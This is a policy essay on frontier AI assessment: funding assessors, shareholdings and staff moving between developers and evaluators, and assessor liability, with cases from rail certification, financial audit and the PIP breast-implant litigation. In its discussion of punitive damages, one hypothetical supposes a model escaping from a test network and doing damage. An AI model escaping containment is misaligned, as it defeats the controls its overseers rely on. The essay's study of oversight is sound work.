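| Pooled fund | Fund | Developers, through the fund | Fund |
| Appointment by a regulator | Regulator | Developer, through a set fee or levy | Regulator |
| Public assessor | Government or legislature | Taxpayers | Government or legislature |
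| Mandatory insurance | Insurer, which the developer selects | Developer, through its premium | Insurer; the developer can change insurer |

When an assessor works under contract to the developer, disclosing the assessor's ties lets readers judge them for themselves. Brundage and colleagues want public registers of conflicts of interest, standard contract terms, cooling-off periods and strict limits on consulting for audited companies. The fee should not depend on the findings, but they consider this insufficient because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work.

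They also want audit firms to avoid depending on any one client for a large share of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which would be difficult to meet in a field with so few clients. An assessor that earned all its income equally from five frontier developers would get 20% from each, which exceeds both limits. It could take on other kinds of work, or the limit for frontier AI could be higher.

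An assessor that accepts no money can also come under pressure. METR and Transluce take no fee for their embedded work, but they need the developer's permission to study unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their criticism to protect future access. For a research organisation, losing access could be worse than losing a fee, since its staff would have nothing comparable to study. A ban on payment would still leave the developer able to withhold access.

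### Experts who hold shares

Many of the people best able to assess frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all would leave too few qualified auditors, but that admitting them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest. Suppose an assessor who used to work for a developer still holds $2 million of its shares. If the assessor's critical report reduced the company's value by 5%, the assessor would lose $100,000, which could easily be more than the fee for writing it.

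Several developers are private companies, so former employees may have to wait for an opportunity to sell their shares. An expert may also own a small part of a developer indirectly, through an index fund or shares in a company that has invested in it. Few people would regard an ordinary pension fund as a serious conflict of interest, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field still needs detailed rules for such cases.

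They propose that a lead auditor should hold no direct shares in the company under audit and disclose any indirect interest. Other team members may hold shares if they disclose them. Someone who recently worked for the company could also carry out a narrow technical task for which a long cooling-off period would be impractical. For example, a former employee who knows how a developer's monitoring software works could explain its logs to the team without deciding whether the monitoring is good enough.

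This arrangement could become a formality if the lead auditor merely signed the specialist's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that risk and suggest that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would help. Their rule on shares covers only the company under audit, so an auditor with shares in a rival could profit from a harsh report. The AI Act's requirement of independence from competitors would address that conflict more directly.

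### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would come to about $10 million to $50 million each for the leading companies, whose capital spending ranges from $19 billion to $100 billion. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs up to $600,000, and even at that price the smallest of these contributions would pay for about 16 audits.

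An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would set minimum requirements for assessors. A protected channel would let assessors report interference. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period. Rotation alone is a weak safeguard. Gujarat had a three-year limit, but auditors who had to leave one plant still wanted the next one to hire them. Rotation might work better if the fund made the new appointment.

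The fund would still need the developers' money. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked a report could stop paying, and its rivals might have little reason to object. The fund could then become cautious about which assessors it chose. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Brundage and colleagues list industry levies and regulator-run funds as possible models, but recommend none of them because there is too little evidence. In January they called for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. In its October announcement, Anthropic still described a pooled fund as a hope for the future.

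### Independence and capacity

A government could instead appoint assessors or employ its own. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, nuclear energy, telecommunications and finance, and finds a trade-off between independence and capacity. Auditors chosen by the audited company can expand quickly and bring in specialists, but they have a reason to be lenient if they want to be chosen again. Auditors chosen by a public authority have more reason to do good work, because the authority decides whether to reappoint them, but public tendering is slow. A public body that does the audits itself answers to the public and can have legal powers of access, but it often cannot hire quickly or match private salaries.

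Governments tend to be more involved in audits when the possible harm is severe, the risks are uncertain and the auditor needs sensitive information. They do much of the work themselves in aviation safety and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors do most of it for radio equipment, where a public body could hardly test every device and a mistake usually does less damage.

On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend dividing the work of assessing frontier AI between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies would take part directly in the most critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings or to information about weapons. Private auditors, under public supervision, could examine company governance and most security measures and run standard tests that need only ordinary access to the model. The division makes sense because it would put the public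 bodies' few experts where a lenient judgement could do the most harm.

They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this. Their calculation assumed a US industry worth $25 billion, and the industry has grown a great deal since. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put the worldwide staff of specialist organisations assessing frontier AI safety at only a few hundred, including more than 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute. One large country could therefore need about as many assessors as the whole field had then. Recruiting them from METR and Apollo Research would make the country's own assessments independent but weaken private assessment.

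Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison shows how governments have divided the work in other industries but does not measure which division prevents more accidents.

### Weil's case against developer-chosen verifiers

Recent American proposals mostly let developers choose their assessor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private bodies, called IVOs, to certify them. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

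Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, opposes this model in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He argues that an IVO that needs repeat business will grade leniently, and that developers will look for a lenient one. Competition between IVOs, which supporters expect to raise standards, would then lower them. Weil compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies whose lenient ratings became notorious in the 2008 financial crisis. The problem would be worse if certification also protected developers from lawsuits, as it would have under California's failed SB 813, because developers would then have a reason to do little more than earn the certificate.

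Supporters of IVOs, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the nonprofit Fathom, argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency and can update their standards faster. In Weil's account, they answer the objection about incentives by noting that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that was too lenient. They also cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a certifier that manufacturers pay and consumers have trusted for generations.

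Weil replies that a state would need much of the expertise it hoped to get from IVOs just to recognise a lenient technical judgement. Fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, and they lost money if it misjudged an electrical product. Manufacturers pay UL today, but their customers want safe products because faulty ones would usually hurt the customers themselves. A cyberattack by an AI model may harm a company that never bought or used the model, so customers put less pressure on the developer.

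The Gujarat experiment supports part of each argument. The regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, yet false reports were still common, so the power to revoke a licence is a weak safeguard if nobody checks the work. But the regulator did not need to repeat every audit. Random checks of a fifth of the readings were part of a system that greatly improved accuracy. A licensing authority could have experts repeat a sample of an IVO's tests, although this would work only for results that someone else can reproduce.

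Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers verify the developers' safety. An insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO but would pay for harm that it had wrongly considered unlikely. It could require better safeguards as a condition of cover and review the policy when a developer began a major training run or released a model's weights. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. Weil answers the objection that nobody has enough data to price AI risks by noting that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had a history of losses.

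A developer would still choose its insurer and could switch to a cheaper one. This is less dangerous than choosing a lenient IVO, because an insurer that charges too little risks its own money. But an insurer wants to set the right price, which is different from preventing harm. It might accept a serious risk if the developer paid a high enough premium, or give little attention to harm that victims would struggle to prove in court.

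Insurance works least well for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and the developer's policy covers $1 billion. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, so the premium would reflect about 2% of the risk. Weil acknowledges this but argues that many precautions against smaller losses, such as stronger containment during tests, also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. For the remaining risk, Weil proposes that developers share liability for one another's disasters, that insurers disclose their risk assessments, and that the government supervise the dangers that premiums do not cover. The government would still need its own experts for the most extreme risks.

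## What should happen when staff move between assessors and developers?

Limits on fees and shareholdings deal with what an assessor's staff gain from a developer today, but they do not cover an engineer who worked for the developer last year or hopes to work there next year. Few people can assess a frontier model, and developers and assessors compete to hire them, so both situations are common.

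Someone who moves from a developer to an assessor may have to judge her own past work. Suppose an engineer designs a filter for harmful requests, joins an assessor three months later and has to examine that filter. She may overlook a flaw for the same reason she missed it the first time.

An assessor's employee who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to soften findings, even before any job offer. They might call a fault minor because the manager who reads the report also interviews applicants. This is hard to detect because someone could honestly reach the same judgement.

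A person can also change roles within one project without changing employer, as the Fyra's certification manager did.

### The certification manager's second job

Mr Borger led the Fyra's certification from July 2004 to December 2008, with the manufacturer, AnsaldoBreda, as the client. According to the Tweede Kamer transcript, he then spent about two years away from the project, including eighteen months on full-time secondment to another client. After he returned and worked on new software for a different high-speed train, the Fyra's operator asked him to help with its application for a Dutch permit, which he did in 2011 and 2012.

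The Tweede Kamer inquiry report explains that the operator applied for the permit in the Netherlands, while the manufacturer applied in Belgium. Borger's new client therefore wanted the inspectorate to accept a file that Borger had helped create. One of his tasks was to pass his colleagues' certification reports to the inspectorate, and he had led the work behind those reports for its first four and a half years.

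He told the committee that, as far as he knew, nobody had held two roles on the Fyra. A committee member pointed out that he had held two himself, one after the other. He replied that during his second job he had no influence on the certification and took no part in the assessments. Before he accepted that job, he and his colleagues had considered whether it was proper and discussed it with the inspectorate and AnsaldoBreda. The company that leased the trains also knew. He stood by his integrity and believed there was no conflict, but understood that an outsider might see one.

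This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he certified a train while working for its operator, but a weaker one to the concern about appearances. The inspectorate had dealt with him for years as an independent certifier, and might have trusted him more than it would have trusted another representative of the operator. There is no evidence that he softened any finding in 2008 in the hope of later work.

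The safeguards came from Borger's employer, whose rules let people switch roles over time. He cited no legal waiting period. His two-year gap resulted from other assignments, and the parties that agreed to his new role included the manufacturer and the operator, which both wanted the train approved.

Mr Van Herwaarden, the official who authorised the Fyra, had also changed roles during his career. He said at his hearing that he had been an inspector for some years and a colleague of Mr Jonkers, who inspected the trains' construction for Lloyd's (Tweede Kamer, *Parlementaire enquête Fyra*, 2015). An authority benefits from recruits with such experience, but the public may reasonably ask how critically these recruits will read certificates from a firm that employs their former colleagues.

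### What the rail rules restrict

The European Commission's Regulation 402/2013 requires an assessment body (AsBo) to be independent, but it has no provision on staff who join or leave one, such as a waiting period. It relies on ISO/IEC 17020, whose 2012 edition requires an inspection body to keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its employees' relationships. An AsBo that hires a manufacturer's engineer must consider her past work and cannot let her assess a system she helped to design, but it otherwise largely chooses how to deal with any conflict of interest.

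Directive 2016/797 bars people from designing, making or selling the products their NoBo assesses, but only while they work as assessors. An engineer could therefore certify a manufacturer's train on Friday, resign, and start work for that manufacturer on Monday.

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers, does include a waiting period. Someone who has provided consultancy on a product may not review its evaluation or decide on its certificate until the period ends. The certification body sets the length, and two years is common, according to a note in the standard. The rule covers only past consultancy, and it does not apply to AsBos.

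The strictest rules apply to public officials. Under the EU's Staff Regulations, anyone who leaves an EU body such as the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) must report new jobs to it for two years. If a job relates to the person's last three years of work there and could conflict with the body's legitimate interests, the body can forbid it or attach conditions. Senior officials normally may not lobby their former colleagues for twelve months after leaving.

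None of these rules stops an assessor's employee from joining a manufacturer whose product she has just assessed, though national law or her employment contract might. European rail law therefore restricts the officials who read assessors' reports more than it restricts the assessors.

### Waiting periods for financial auditors

Financial auditors face firmer limits. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on the company's audit for that firm in the previous year. In the EU, the person who led an audit must wait a year before taking a key management post at the client, or two years if the client is a listed company, a bank or an insurer.

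| Rule | Person covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifier's employee who gave consultancy on the product | Set by the certifier, often two years |
| EU Staff Regulations | Official leaving an EU body | Must report new jobs for two years; the body can forbid some |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Member of the audit team who becomes a top executive at the client | One year, or the firm cannot do the audit |
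| EU audit law | Lead auditor who takes a key management post at the client | One year, or two for listed companies, banks and insurers |

American rules also cover moves in the other direction. Someone who leaves a client to join its audit firm may not help audit any period in which she worked for the client.

These audit rules would need changes before they suited frontier AI. They mainly restrict senior appointments, so a junior auditor can usually join a client's accounts department at once. A developer is more likely to hire an assessor as a researcher than as its finance chief, and rules copied from audit would not cover research jobs.

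The American penalty could also backfire for frontier AI. A large company that loses one accounting firm can turn to another, but AI assessors are few. If hiring one member of an assessment team disqualified the whole organisation for a year, a developer could get rid of a strict assessor by offering one of its staff a job. The EU approach avoids this because it restricts the person.

### Careers across developers, evaluators and governments

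Several prominent people in AI assessment used to work for AI developers. Paul Christiano led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before leading research at the UK institute.

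Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025, now appears on METR's list of technical staff. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on policy until 2024 and then founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. He was also lead author on the proposal for AI Assurance Levels, so a strict ban on former developer staff would have excluded one of the main advocates of outside audits.

No public register records how often people move from assessors to developers. Competition for staff is strong, since METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Such salaries reduce the temptation to leave but do not remove it, because a developer can also offer shares, which a nonprofit does not have.

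The published conflict policies cover money more fully than careers. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. The published details do not mention former or future employers. An evaluator who sold all her shares in OpenAI last month, or who has an interview there next month, might therefore have no conflict under Apollo's wording.

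Government staff usually face wider rules. For up to two years after they leave, British civil servants may need permission to take some outside jobs. A department can also impose a waiting period. At least one developer, OpenAI, provides for cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors.

### What movement contributes

A developer's former employee knows things that no document request would reveal. She may know that engineers run experimental models on a cluster that the company's monitoring does not cover. An assessor who lacks such a colleague might read the monitoring reports for months without asking about the cluster.

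Borger made a similar argument when he defended Lloyd's practice of moving specialists between engineering, maintenance and certification. He said the assessors on the Fyra generally had ten to twenty years of experience, and that Lloyd's had been almost the only firm able to certify the train when AnsaldoBreda chose it. If a country has only one capable certifier, a ban on hiring from industry could leave the country without one.

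Movement towards developers can help too. A former assessor can show a developer's engineers what evidence a safety case needs and which excuses are already familiar to assessors. But she also knows the assessor's methods. If a proposer hires the person who wrote an AsBo's detailed strategy, the AsBo gains little by keeping that strategy secret.

### Do prospective jobs make inspectors lenient?

Research in other fields has found both leniency and strictness. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Compared with agencies unaffected by the moves, the analysts had given their future employers inflated ratings before leaving.

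In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found a similar pattern at the US patent office. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, so a rule that covers only completed moves would miss part of the problem.

Evidence from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces financial law, gives some support to the opposite view, that the prospect of a job in industry can make staff stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, found that lawyers who pursued cases more aggressively were generally more likely to move to law firms that defend such cases. A tough record showed future employers that a lawyer was good at the job. It also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

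The difference probably depends on what the new employer wants. A law firm that defends companies against the commission benefits from hiring a lawyer who was hard to beat, and the commission's case was not against the firm. A credit analyst who joins a company she rated has already helped or harmed it with her rating. AI assessors who join a developer they have assessed are more like the credit analyst. However, developers also want people who can find difficult faults, so an assessor might impress them with a severe report. The studies justify precautions but do not show that every assessor who later joins a developer was lenient.

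### A team of twenty

Suppose an assessor employs 20 specialists and works for four developers. Each year four specialists leave for developers, and the assessor replaces them with four people hired from developers. New recruits may not work on their former employer's files for two years. If no recent recruit leaves, eight of the 20 specialists will always be barred from a former employer's files after the second year.

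The effect on each developer's files depends on where the recruits come from and how far the exclusion extends.

| Yearly recruits and rule | Available for A | For B | For C | For D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from each developer | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Two from A, one each from B and C | 16 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| All four from A | 12 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Any mix, with exclusion from rivals' files too | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

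When recruits come from every developer, the exclusion takes few people off any one file. The number rises if one company supplies most of the recruits, or if the assessor also bars them from work on their former employer's rivals. There is a case for the wider bar, because a recruit from A may still hold a grudge against B or know secrets that would help A's competitors. But in this example it would take 40% of the team off every file.

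An assessor can also have enough staff in total but too few with particular skills. If only four of the 20 specialise in cyberattacks and two of them came recently from A, half the cyber specialists cannot work on A's files. A small embedded team would run short sooner. If two of the six METR employees at Anthropic had recently worked for Anthropic, a similar rule would leave four.

Staff who leave for a developer do not reduce these numbers once the assessor has replaced them, but the assessor has to keep them off that developer's files before they go. If each of the four who leave in a year spends three months negotiating and working out a notice period, that adds up to twelve months, so on average one specialist would be off one developer's files at any time. Over five years, 20 former members would have joined developers, as many as the team employs.

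### Bans, waiting periods and exclusions

A permanent ban on moves would remove assessors' hope of a job with a developer, but it would also discourage people from becoming assessors. A young researcher would have to give up most of the best-paid jobs in her field to spend two years at a nonprofit. If the ban also stopped the team of 20 from hiring developers' former staff, and the team could not find replacements elsewhere, it would shrink to 12 in two years.

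Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions but do not set their length. They would require auditors to justify and prominently disclose any exception for a recent employee with a narrow technical task.

A waiting period works better for staff who leave an assessor for a developer than for those who move the other way. A recruit from a developer can work on other developers' files in the meantime. An assessor who knows she must wait a year before joining a developer is less tempted by a job there while she writes her report on it. The rule needs to cover research posts as well as management. It could apply only to developers she has assessed recently, so that she could still join other employers.

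Requiring an assessor's staff to wait a year before joining a developer they assessed may need legislation. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are based, voids most contracts that stop employees from taking jobs elsewhere, so an assessor there could not simply write the wait into its employment contracts. A developer could promise not to hire members of the team that assessed it, but agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff can break competition law.

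Excluding people from particular files needs less legal support, because an assessor already decides which of its staff work on what. The assessor also needs a way to keep information from the people it excludes. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which limit what each employee knows. METR designed them mainly to prevent leaks, but similar silos could keep a former OpenAI researcher away from OpenAI's files. The barrier is weaker in a small office, where the researcher may eat lunch every day with the people assessing her old team.

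The exclusion should also apply as soon as an employee starts talking to a developer about a job. International ethics rules for accountants require audit firms to have their staff report such talks with a client. An AI assessor could require the same, then take the employee off work on that developer and have a colleague check their recent findings. Employees might hide early conversations, so the assessor would have to make reporting routine and not punish anyone for it.

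Disclosure is the least burdensome option and excludes nobody. A report could list each team member's employers over the past five years and any move to the developer within a year of publication. Readers could then compare the findings of people who later joined the developer with those of people who didn't. But a reader who learns that the lead assessor used to work for the developer still cannot tell whether this changed a conclusion. Disclosure works best as a supplement to rules that exclude such staff, particularly where an assessor has had to make an exception to those rules.

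Paid leave makes a waiting period easier to accept. The assessor keeps a departing employee on its payroll for some months without access to any files, so her knowledge of current tests is less useful by the time she starts her new job. If the four employees who leave each year each earned $400,000 a year and took six months, the leave would cost $800,000 a year, more than the upper estimate for a basic audit. A nonprofit could hardly afford that. A fund that all developers paid into could cover it, but if the new employer paid her directly, she would be on a developer's payroll before she had left the assessor.

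## When should an assessor be liable for a wrong judgement?

A competent, independent assessor can still approve a system that goes on to hurt people, and somebody then has to bear the cost. Liability gives an assessor more reason to check carefully, but an assessor that is liable for every mistake may refuse the work.

An assessor can make a wrong judgement without being careless, and most of the law on assessors' liability is meant to separate carelessness from bad luck. In Hong Kong, the railway regulator's advisers thought that even an independent software audit could have missed the error behind the 2019 collision. Lloyd's Register Rail is easier to criticise for its work on the Cambrian lines, where it closed its most serious observation on thin evidence.

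### Clients, strangers and accreditation bodies

An assessor's liability to its client comes from their contract. Suppose an AsBo approves new signalling, and the infrastructure manager later has to spend €10 million replacing faulty software. The manager could claim that the AsBo had not done the work it promised, and the AsBo would reply that controlling the hazard was the manager's job. Contracts often limit such claims to a multiple of the fee.

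These claims do little to protect the public. A client seldom complains about a favourable report until something fails, and Langenbucher points out that the client may then prefer not to sue an assessor that was its accomplice. The threat of a contract claim can even encourage leniency, because a developer that loses a month's sales to a harsh report knows its loss at once and has lawyers to pursue it, while the people a lenient report will harm do not yet know they will be harmed.

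An injured stranger has no contract with the assessor, so she usually has to show that the assessor owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her injury. The assessor may answer that it worked only for its client, that it did everything the rules required, or that the manufacturer would have hidden the fault anyway.

An accreditation body can withdraw accreditation without waiting for an accident. Withdrawal threatens the assessor's whole business, but it does not compensate victims and has no effect on an AI assessor that was never accredited.

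### Who stays responsible on the railway

An assessor's mistake does not relieve a railway company of its own duties, because the proposer still signs the safety declaration and the applicant for a NoBo's certificate still signs the "EC" declaration. After an accident, passengers would normally claim against the train operator or infrastructure manager, which could then try to recover some of the money from the manufacturer or the assessor.

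Regulation 402/2013 and Directive 2016/797 do not specify when an assessor must compensate a passenger, so this depends on national law. The directive requires a NoBo to carry liability insurance, but sets no minimum amount. The requirement does not apply if the state assumes the liability under national law or carries out the assessment itself. ISO/IEC 17020 requires an AsBo only to make adequate provision for its liabilities, for example through insurance or reserves.

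The AI Act similarly requires its notified bodies to have "appropriate" insurance. According to Langenbucher, the Act does not make clear whether the policy should cover claims by the company that hired the notified body or claims by third parties, though the former is more likely. Like the Act's other rules for notified bodies, this one does not bind METR or Apollo Research.

Official inquiries into rail failures do not decide who owes damages. RAIB does not determine liability, and the Dutch committee on the Fyra was not a court. Europe's leading dispute over a notified body's liability is about breast implants.

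### The PIP implants

In October 2002, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, began filling implants with an unapproved industrial silicone. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification group that had first approved PIP's quality system in 1997. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month.

PIP was bankrupt, so the women who had received its implants could expect little from it. Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“* reports that PIP's insurance covered only harm that occurred in France, and that in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that this limit was not discrimination on grounds of nationality. Many women therefore turned to the certifier.

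One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. Its auditors had visited PIP eight times in ten years, always by appointment, and never read the company's business records or had an implant tested. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of a notified body. The Court's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually called *Schmitt*, held that a notified body has no general duty to arrive unannounced, test devices or examine business records. But it must stay alert, and if evidence suggests that a device may not comply with the law, it must take every step needed to fulfil its duties, including suspending or withdrawing a certificate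 where necessary.

The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients. This did not give Schmitt a right to compensation, because the directive on medical devices did not specify when a notified body must pay. The duty to carry insurance did not create such a right either. National law governs when a notified body is liable, but it must treat these claims no worse than similar domestic ones and must not make them practically impossible.

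The point about insurance also applies outside medicine, because the rail directive and the AI Act contain similar clauses. A notified body can have insurance for injuries even if its national law never requires it to compensate the people injured.

The alertness test would also suit a factory audit like those on the Fyra. Under it, Lloyd's could rely on announced visits until something looked wrong. The welding of rusty parts was such a warning, and Lloyd's acted on it. It is harder to say whether the careless finishing should have made its auditors look further.

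### Opposite results in Germany and France

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, dismissed Schmitt's appeal in *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017). According to Langenbucher's summary, the court held that TÜV Rheinland could rely on PIP's documents and had no duty to make surprise visits or check what was in the implants.

Three years later, the same court held in *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (Bundesgerichtshof, 2020) that patients could not claim under the contract between PIP and its certifier. It left open a claim in tort, the law of wrongs between people who have no contract, and sent that case back to a court in Nuremberg. German law therefore allows a patient to sue a notified body, but she has to prove that it broke a duty.

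TÜV's liability also depends on the job it is doing. When it carries out Germany's compulsory vehicle inspections, it exercises public authority, and claims for its mistakes go to the state. When it works as a notified body, it is a private contractor and is liable for its own mistakes.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found the company and its French sister company liable in 2013. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared them in July 2015, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. France's highest civil court annulled that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). The Paris judges found against TÜV in May 2021 but rejected many of the claims. TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the decision contradicted both *Schmitt* and a ruling from Versailles that January.

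In a separate case with more than 8,500 parties, the appeal court in Aix also found TÜV liable. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, upheld that finding because of PIP's purchasing records. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years. It had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the database but left the figures for the approved gel unchanged. The auditors had checked the purchasing department in November 2004.

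The judges considered this an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. The auditors could also have asked the supplier of the approved gel how much it had delivered.

TÜV argued that this reversed the logic of *Schmitt*. To find the mismatch, its auditors would have had to pick one gel out of many raw materials, work out how much of it a particular type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. In TÜV's view, a notified body has to do such work only after a warning, so the result cannot itself be the warning. TÜV added that, until late 2009, PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other manufacturers'.

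The objection has force for small discrepancies, but it is weaker for a year without any purchases. TÜV's own auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit. An auditor who saw that no main ingredient had been bought all year would have had reason to ask why, without doing a complicated calculation.

In a second judgment from the same day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation criticised the French sister company's auditors. They had found large and recurring departures from the approved quality system, for example in sterilisation, but played these down and recommended keeping the certificate. They had also grown steadily closer to PIP. The court allowed compensation for anxiety. It also allowed compensation to women and distributors outside the EU, because buyers there trust the European safety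 mark too.

The 2023 rulings settled TÜV's responsibility in France, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, but they left open how much it owed. The Aix court had ordered compensation for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the court itself reasoned that the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent that part of the case to Lyon. A certifier should not have to pay for harm that even a careful audit would have come too late to prevent.

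The claims can far exceed what a certifier earns from one client. In 2018 a lawyer for the victims estimated that 400,000 women could claim €15,000 each, or €6 billion in total. TÜV maintained that nobody could have detected the fraud within its legal task. Langenbucher notes that the EU now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits, so a future court will have a clearer rule to apply.

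### The sinking of the *Nicholas H*

In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, protected an assessor from liability even assuming it had been careless. The *Nicholas H* was carrying metals from South America in 1986 when its hull cracked. A surveyor from a classification society, a body that inspects ships and certifies them as fit to sail, called for permanent repairs but accepted temporary welding after the shipowner objected. The ship sank about a week later with cargo worth some $6 million.

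The cargo's owners recovered $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability was limited by law, and sued the society for the rest. The Lords ruled by four to one that the society owed them no duty of care. Lord Steyn reasoned that international rules already divided such losses between shipowners and cargo owners, who insured themselves accordingly. He said that claims against the society would upset that division and add another layer of insurance. Societies might also refuse to survey the ships that most needed it, for fear of liability. Lord Lloyd dissented because he saw an ordinary case of carelessness that had caused physical damage.

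The ruling gives assessors less protection against claims for injury, because the case was about loss of property. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in a crash. An injured train passenger in England could rely on that decision in a claim against an AsBo.

A hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack would fall between the two cases. It has lost property or money, like the cargo's owners, but it has no contract with the developer, and there are no international rules on which losses it should insure. Lord Steyn's main argument would therefore be hard to use against it, though his worry about defensive assessors would still apply.

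### What extra care is worth

Suppose a developer pays an assessor $2 million to judge a system that could cause $5 billion of harm. With ordinary care, the chance that the assessor approves a harmful system is 1%. More thorough tests, which cost an extra $500,000, reduce it to 0.4%. This reduction of 0.6 percentage points saves society an expected $30 million, far more than the tests cost.

Now suppose the assessor has to pay for any harm that follows a wrong approval, but only up to $20 million. The extra tests would then save it 0.6% of $20 million, or $120,000, so an assessor that considered only its own money would not spend $500,000 on them.

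If the limit were removed, even the careful assessor would face an expected bill of $20 million (0.4% of $5 billion) for a job that pays $2 million. It would have to charge more than ten times as much or decline the work. An insurer would face the same expected bill.

| Limit on liability | What extra care saves the assessor | Expected liability with extra care |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $120,000 | $80,000 |
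| $100 million | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| None | $30 million | $20 million |

Full liability could also leave the field to firms that cannot pay the damages. An assessor with $10 million in assets that was held liable for $5 billion would go bankrupt and lose its $10 million, so the extra tests would be worth only $60,000 to it. Large firms would leave first because they have more to lose.

In this example, a limit of $100 million works better than either extreme. The extra tests save the assessor more than they cost, and its remaining expected liability is a fifth of its fee. But victims of the full $5 billion loss would recover only 2% of it from the assessor. A real legislature would also have to set the limit without knowing the probabilities. And if an insurer charged careful and careless assessors the same premium, it would remove most of the incentive to be careful.

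Weil suggests another way to deal with harms that no defendant could pay for. After a near miss, courts would award punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe that nearly happened. If a model escaped from a test network and did $1 million of damage, the developer might owe far more, because the same failure could have cost billions. Weil proposes this for developers, and applying it to an assessor with a $2 million fee would raise the same problem as unlimited liability.

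### Four liability rules compared

The example assumes strict liability, under which the assessor pays for a wrong approval however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts could always recognise reasonable care, a careful assessor would owe nothing, and no limit would be needed.

But courts make mistakes. If they wrongly found the careful assessor negligent in one of every five failures, its expected liability without a limit would be a fifth of $20 million, or $4 million, which is still twice its fee. A negligence rule therefore works best where the assessor can know in advance what a court will expect. Rail has standards and detailed guidance for AsBos, while frontier AI has much less.

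| Rule | When a careful assessor is wrong | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | It pays | Victims need not prove carelessness | May drive out firms that have most to lose |
| Negligence | It should not have to pay | Rewards care | Unpredictable where standards are vague |
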